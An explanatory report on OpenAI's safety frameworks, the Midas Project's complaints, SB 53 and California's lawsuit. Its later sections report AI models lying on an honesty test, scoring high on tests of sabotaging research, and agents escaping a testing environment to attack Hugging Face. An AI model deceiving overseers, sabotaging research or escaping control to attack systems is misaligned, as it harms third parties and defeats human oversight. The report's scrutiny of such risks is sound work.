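In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises a report on each model covered by either law and says it also publishes details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". The framework makes no such promise for models outside both laws. OpenAI may run lighter tests on updated versions of covered models, and under the European rules it can leave an existing report unchanged if it considers the updated model similarly safe or safer.

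OpenAI has recently published more than these rules require. It released a short addendum with updated safety scores for *GPT-5.1*, an incremental update, and a card for *GPT-Live*, a pair of voice models that includes a mini version for free users. A release like GPT-4.1 would probably get at least an addendum today. But if the model fell below the legal thresholds, publishing one would still be OpenAI's choice, as it was in April 2025.

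## The Midas Project's grades and complaint, and OpenAI's replies

The Seoul text made nobody responsible for checking on the companies, so outsiders did it, including the Midas Project, a nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston. It graded OpenAI and the other signers in February 2025. A year later, it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, which California law by then required it to follow.

### The Seoul Tracker

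The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker, a report card on the sixteen original signers, went online on 10 February 2025, the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, so OpenAI's grade was a B- or lower.

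The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks that safety experts had warned about. These included misuse of AI for biological weapons and hacking, models acting autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and named OpenAI and Microsoft in its criticism.

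That criticism fits OpenAI's framework at the time, the beta version of December 2023. The framework gave a rough figure for Medium risk in cybersecurity, but none for how much help with biological weapons would count as meaningful.

The letter grades reflect The Midas Project's judgment of quality as well as compliance. By its count, six companies had done everything they promised, but none of them earned better than a B-. Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out.

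The tracker is weak evidence about system cards because it dealt mainly with written frameworks, not with how companies applied them to particular models. OpenAI also replaced its framework two months later. The first grades came before both the deep research card and the release of GPT-4.1. The Midas Project did not mention in its press release that Pro subscribers had by then been using deep research for 17 days without a card.

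There is no known public reply from OpenAI to the tracker. The closest thing to one is the company's update for the Paris summit, but OpenAI published that three days before the tracker appeared.

### How other assessments rate OpenAI

Three other assessments help to put the tracker in context: Wang, Huang and colleagues' 2025 study of the White House commitments; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI; and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which a panel of reviewers graded nine companies.

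| Assessment | What it measures | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept eight White House commitments, up to the end of 2024 | 83%, the highest of sixteen companies |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Twelve companies' written frameworks, on 65 criteria | No higher than 34%, the top score, which went to Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six areas, on 37 indicators | C overall, C+ for safety frameworks, B- for information sharing |

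The first two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, some of which were easy to keep. SaferAI rated the companies' plans for managing severe risks. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. SaferAI also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

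The index comes closest to the subject of system cards because information sharing is one of its six areas and has the most indicators. OpenAI's B- there was its best grade in any area, level with Google DeepMind's and behind Anthropic's B+. OpenAI came second overall, although its grade had fallen from a C+ the previous winter. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

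OpenAI therefore tends to score near the top of a group that scores poorly overall. None of these assessments settles whether it should have published a system card for GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before that model's release, SaferAI graded frameworks rather than system cards, and the index appeared more than a year after the release.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

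On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with a system card. The model is built for programming and can work through long tasks as an agent. The Midas Project objected to what the card revealed rather than to a missing report.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it could not rule it out, and the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI therefore announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

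Some of those safeguards protect against customers misusing the model, and OpenAI described several of these, including monitoring and special access for people who defend computer systems. Others protect against the model itself, in case it deceives the people running it, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards of the second kind for any model rated High for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deploying the model.

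Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbidden them to make misleading statements about their compliance. A few months earlier, the dispute would have been only about a voluntary policy. Each developer still writes its own framework. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

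### OpenAI's reply and the critics' answer

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had already explained in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could seem to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

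OpenAI then argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and on the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the capability.

Critics rejected the claim that the rules were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed and reported that Steven Adler had looked into OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

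OpenAI's position is difficult to defend because the company conceded in its own note that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards. A law that binds companies to their published frameworks would mean little if they could decide afterwards what those frameworks meant. In its favor, OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on launch day and explained why it held it. It had done neither when it narrowed its statements about system cards in 2025.

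Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI needed the safeguards even on its own interpretation. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so it should have applied the same caution. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

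The cybersecurity test results pointed toward a High rating, whereas OpenAI says the autonomy results pointed away from one. The strength of this defence depends on the quality of the indirect tests, and OpenAI was advertising the same model for "long-running tasks". In April 2025 it had also moved long-range autonomy from its main tracked categories to a group for further research. A review of the revised document, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected at the time that autonomy was advancing too quickly for this change. On OpenAI's reading, important safeguards therefore depended on a capability that the company did not formally track and could not reliably measure.

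The critics have the better case. OpenAI probably failed to follow its framework as an ordinary reader would understand it. No court has ruled on whether it broke SB 53.

xAI, like OpenAI, has claimed an exception to a rule when following it became inconvenient. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

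### What the card let outsiders check

The 2025 cases were about missing information. With GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could compare the card's rating with the framework, and the safeguards did not seem to match. They found OpenAI's explanation on page 29. Within five days of the launch, Fortune was reporting the dispute and OpenAI was answering questions about it.

The card also included test results that helped outsiders judge how much the disputed safeguards mattered. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, scored the model at 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but found low rates of covert deception.

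GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialized model, and at first OpenAI offered it only in Codex, its programming tool. The company could have tried to avoid this dispute by arguing, as it had with GPT-4.1, that this was not a frontier model. Instead it published a card at launch, though a fairly thin one. Mowshowitz counted 33 pages, against 212 for the Claude model that Anthropic released the same day, and complained that OpenAI had said nothing about many risks.

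He also thought California might punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it, while a company with a vaguer framework or a less candid card would face no trouble. This is a weakness in the law, because the ban on misleading statements limits what a company can hide but doesn't stop it from promising less. Gallagher cites Anthropic, which published a separate and much thinner framework for legal purposes just before SB 53 took effect, leaving its more detailed policy voluntary.

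The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid such a fine. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in accounting. She also reports the opposite view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write the best rules into law.

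### A second complaint and the attorney general

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of also failing to follow its newer Frontier Governance Framework, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Under that framework, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

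OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The cards did contain Preparedness results, including a rating of Critical, the highest level, for Astra's hacking ability. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so those results cannot replace the missing tier.

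This charge resembles the GPT-4.1 case more than the GPT-5.3-Codex charge did, because it concerns information that OpenAI left out. The company may have assigned the tiers internally, but readers of the cards cannot tell. The charge is also simpler because it does not depend on a disputed phrase.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no known enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026 his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office did act after agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, the California Department of Justice (2026) said it had opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September.

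Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The department alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

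The lawsuit and the February complaint both involve OpenAI's internal use of its models. The safeguards that OpenAI said it did not need for GPT-5.3-Codex were meant for internal use of models with strong hacking abilities, and the July attack began inside OpenAI's research environment. That makes the Midas Project's concern seem justified, but those safeguards might not have prevented the attack, which involved different, experimental models.
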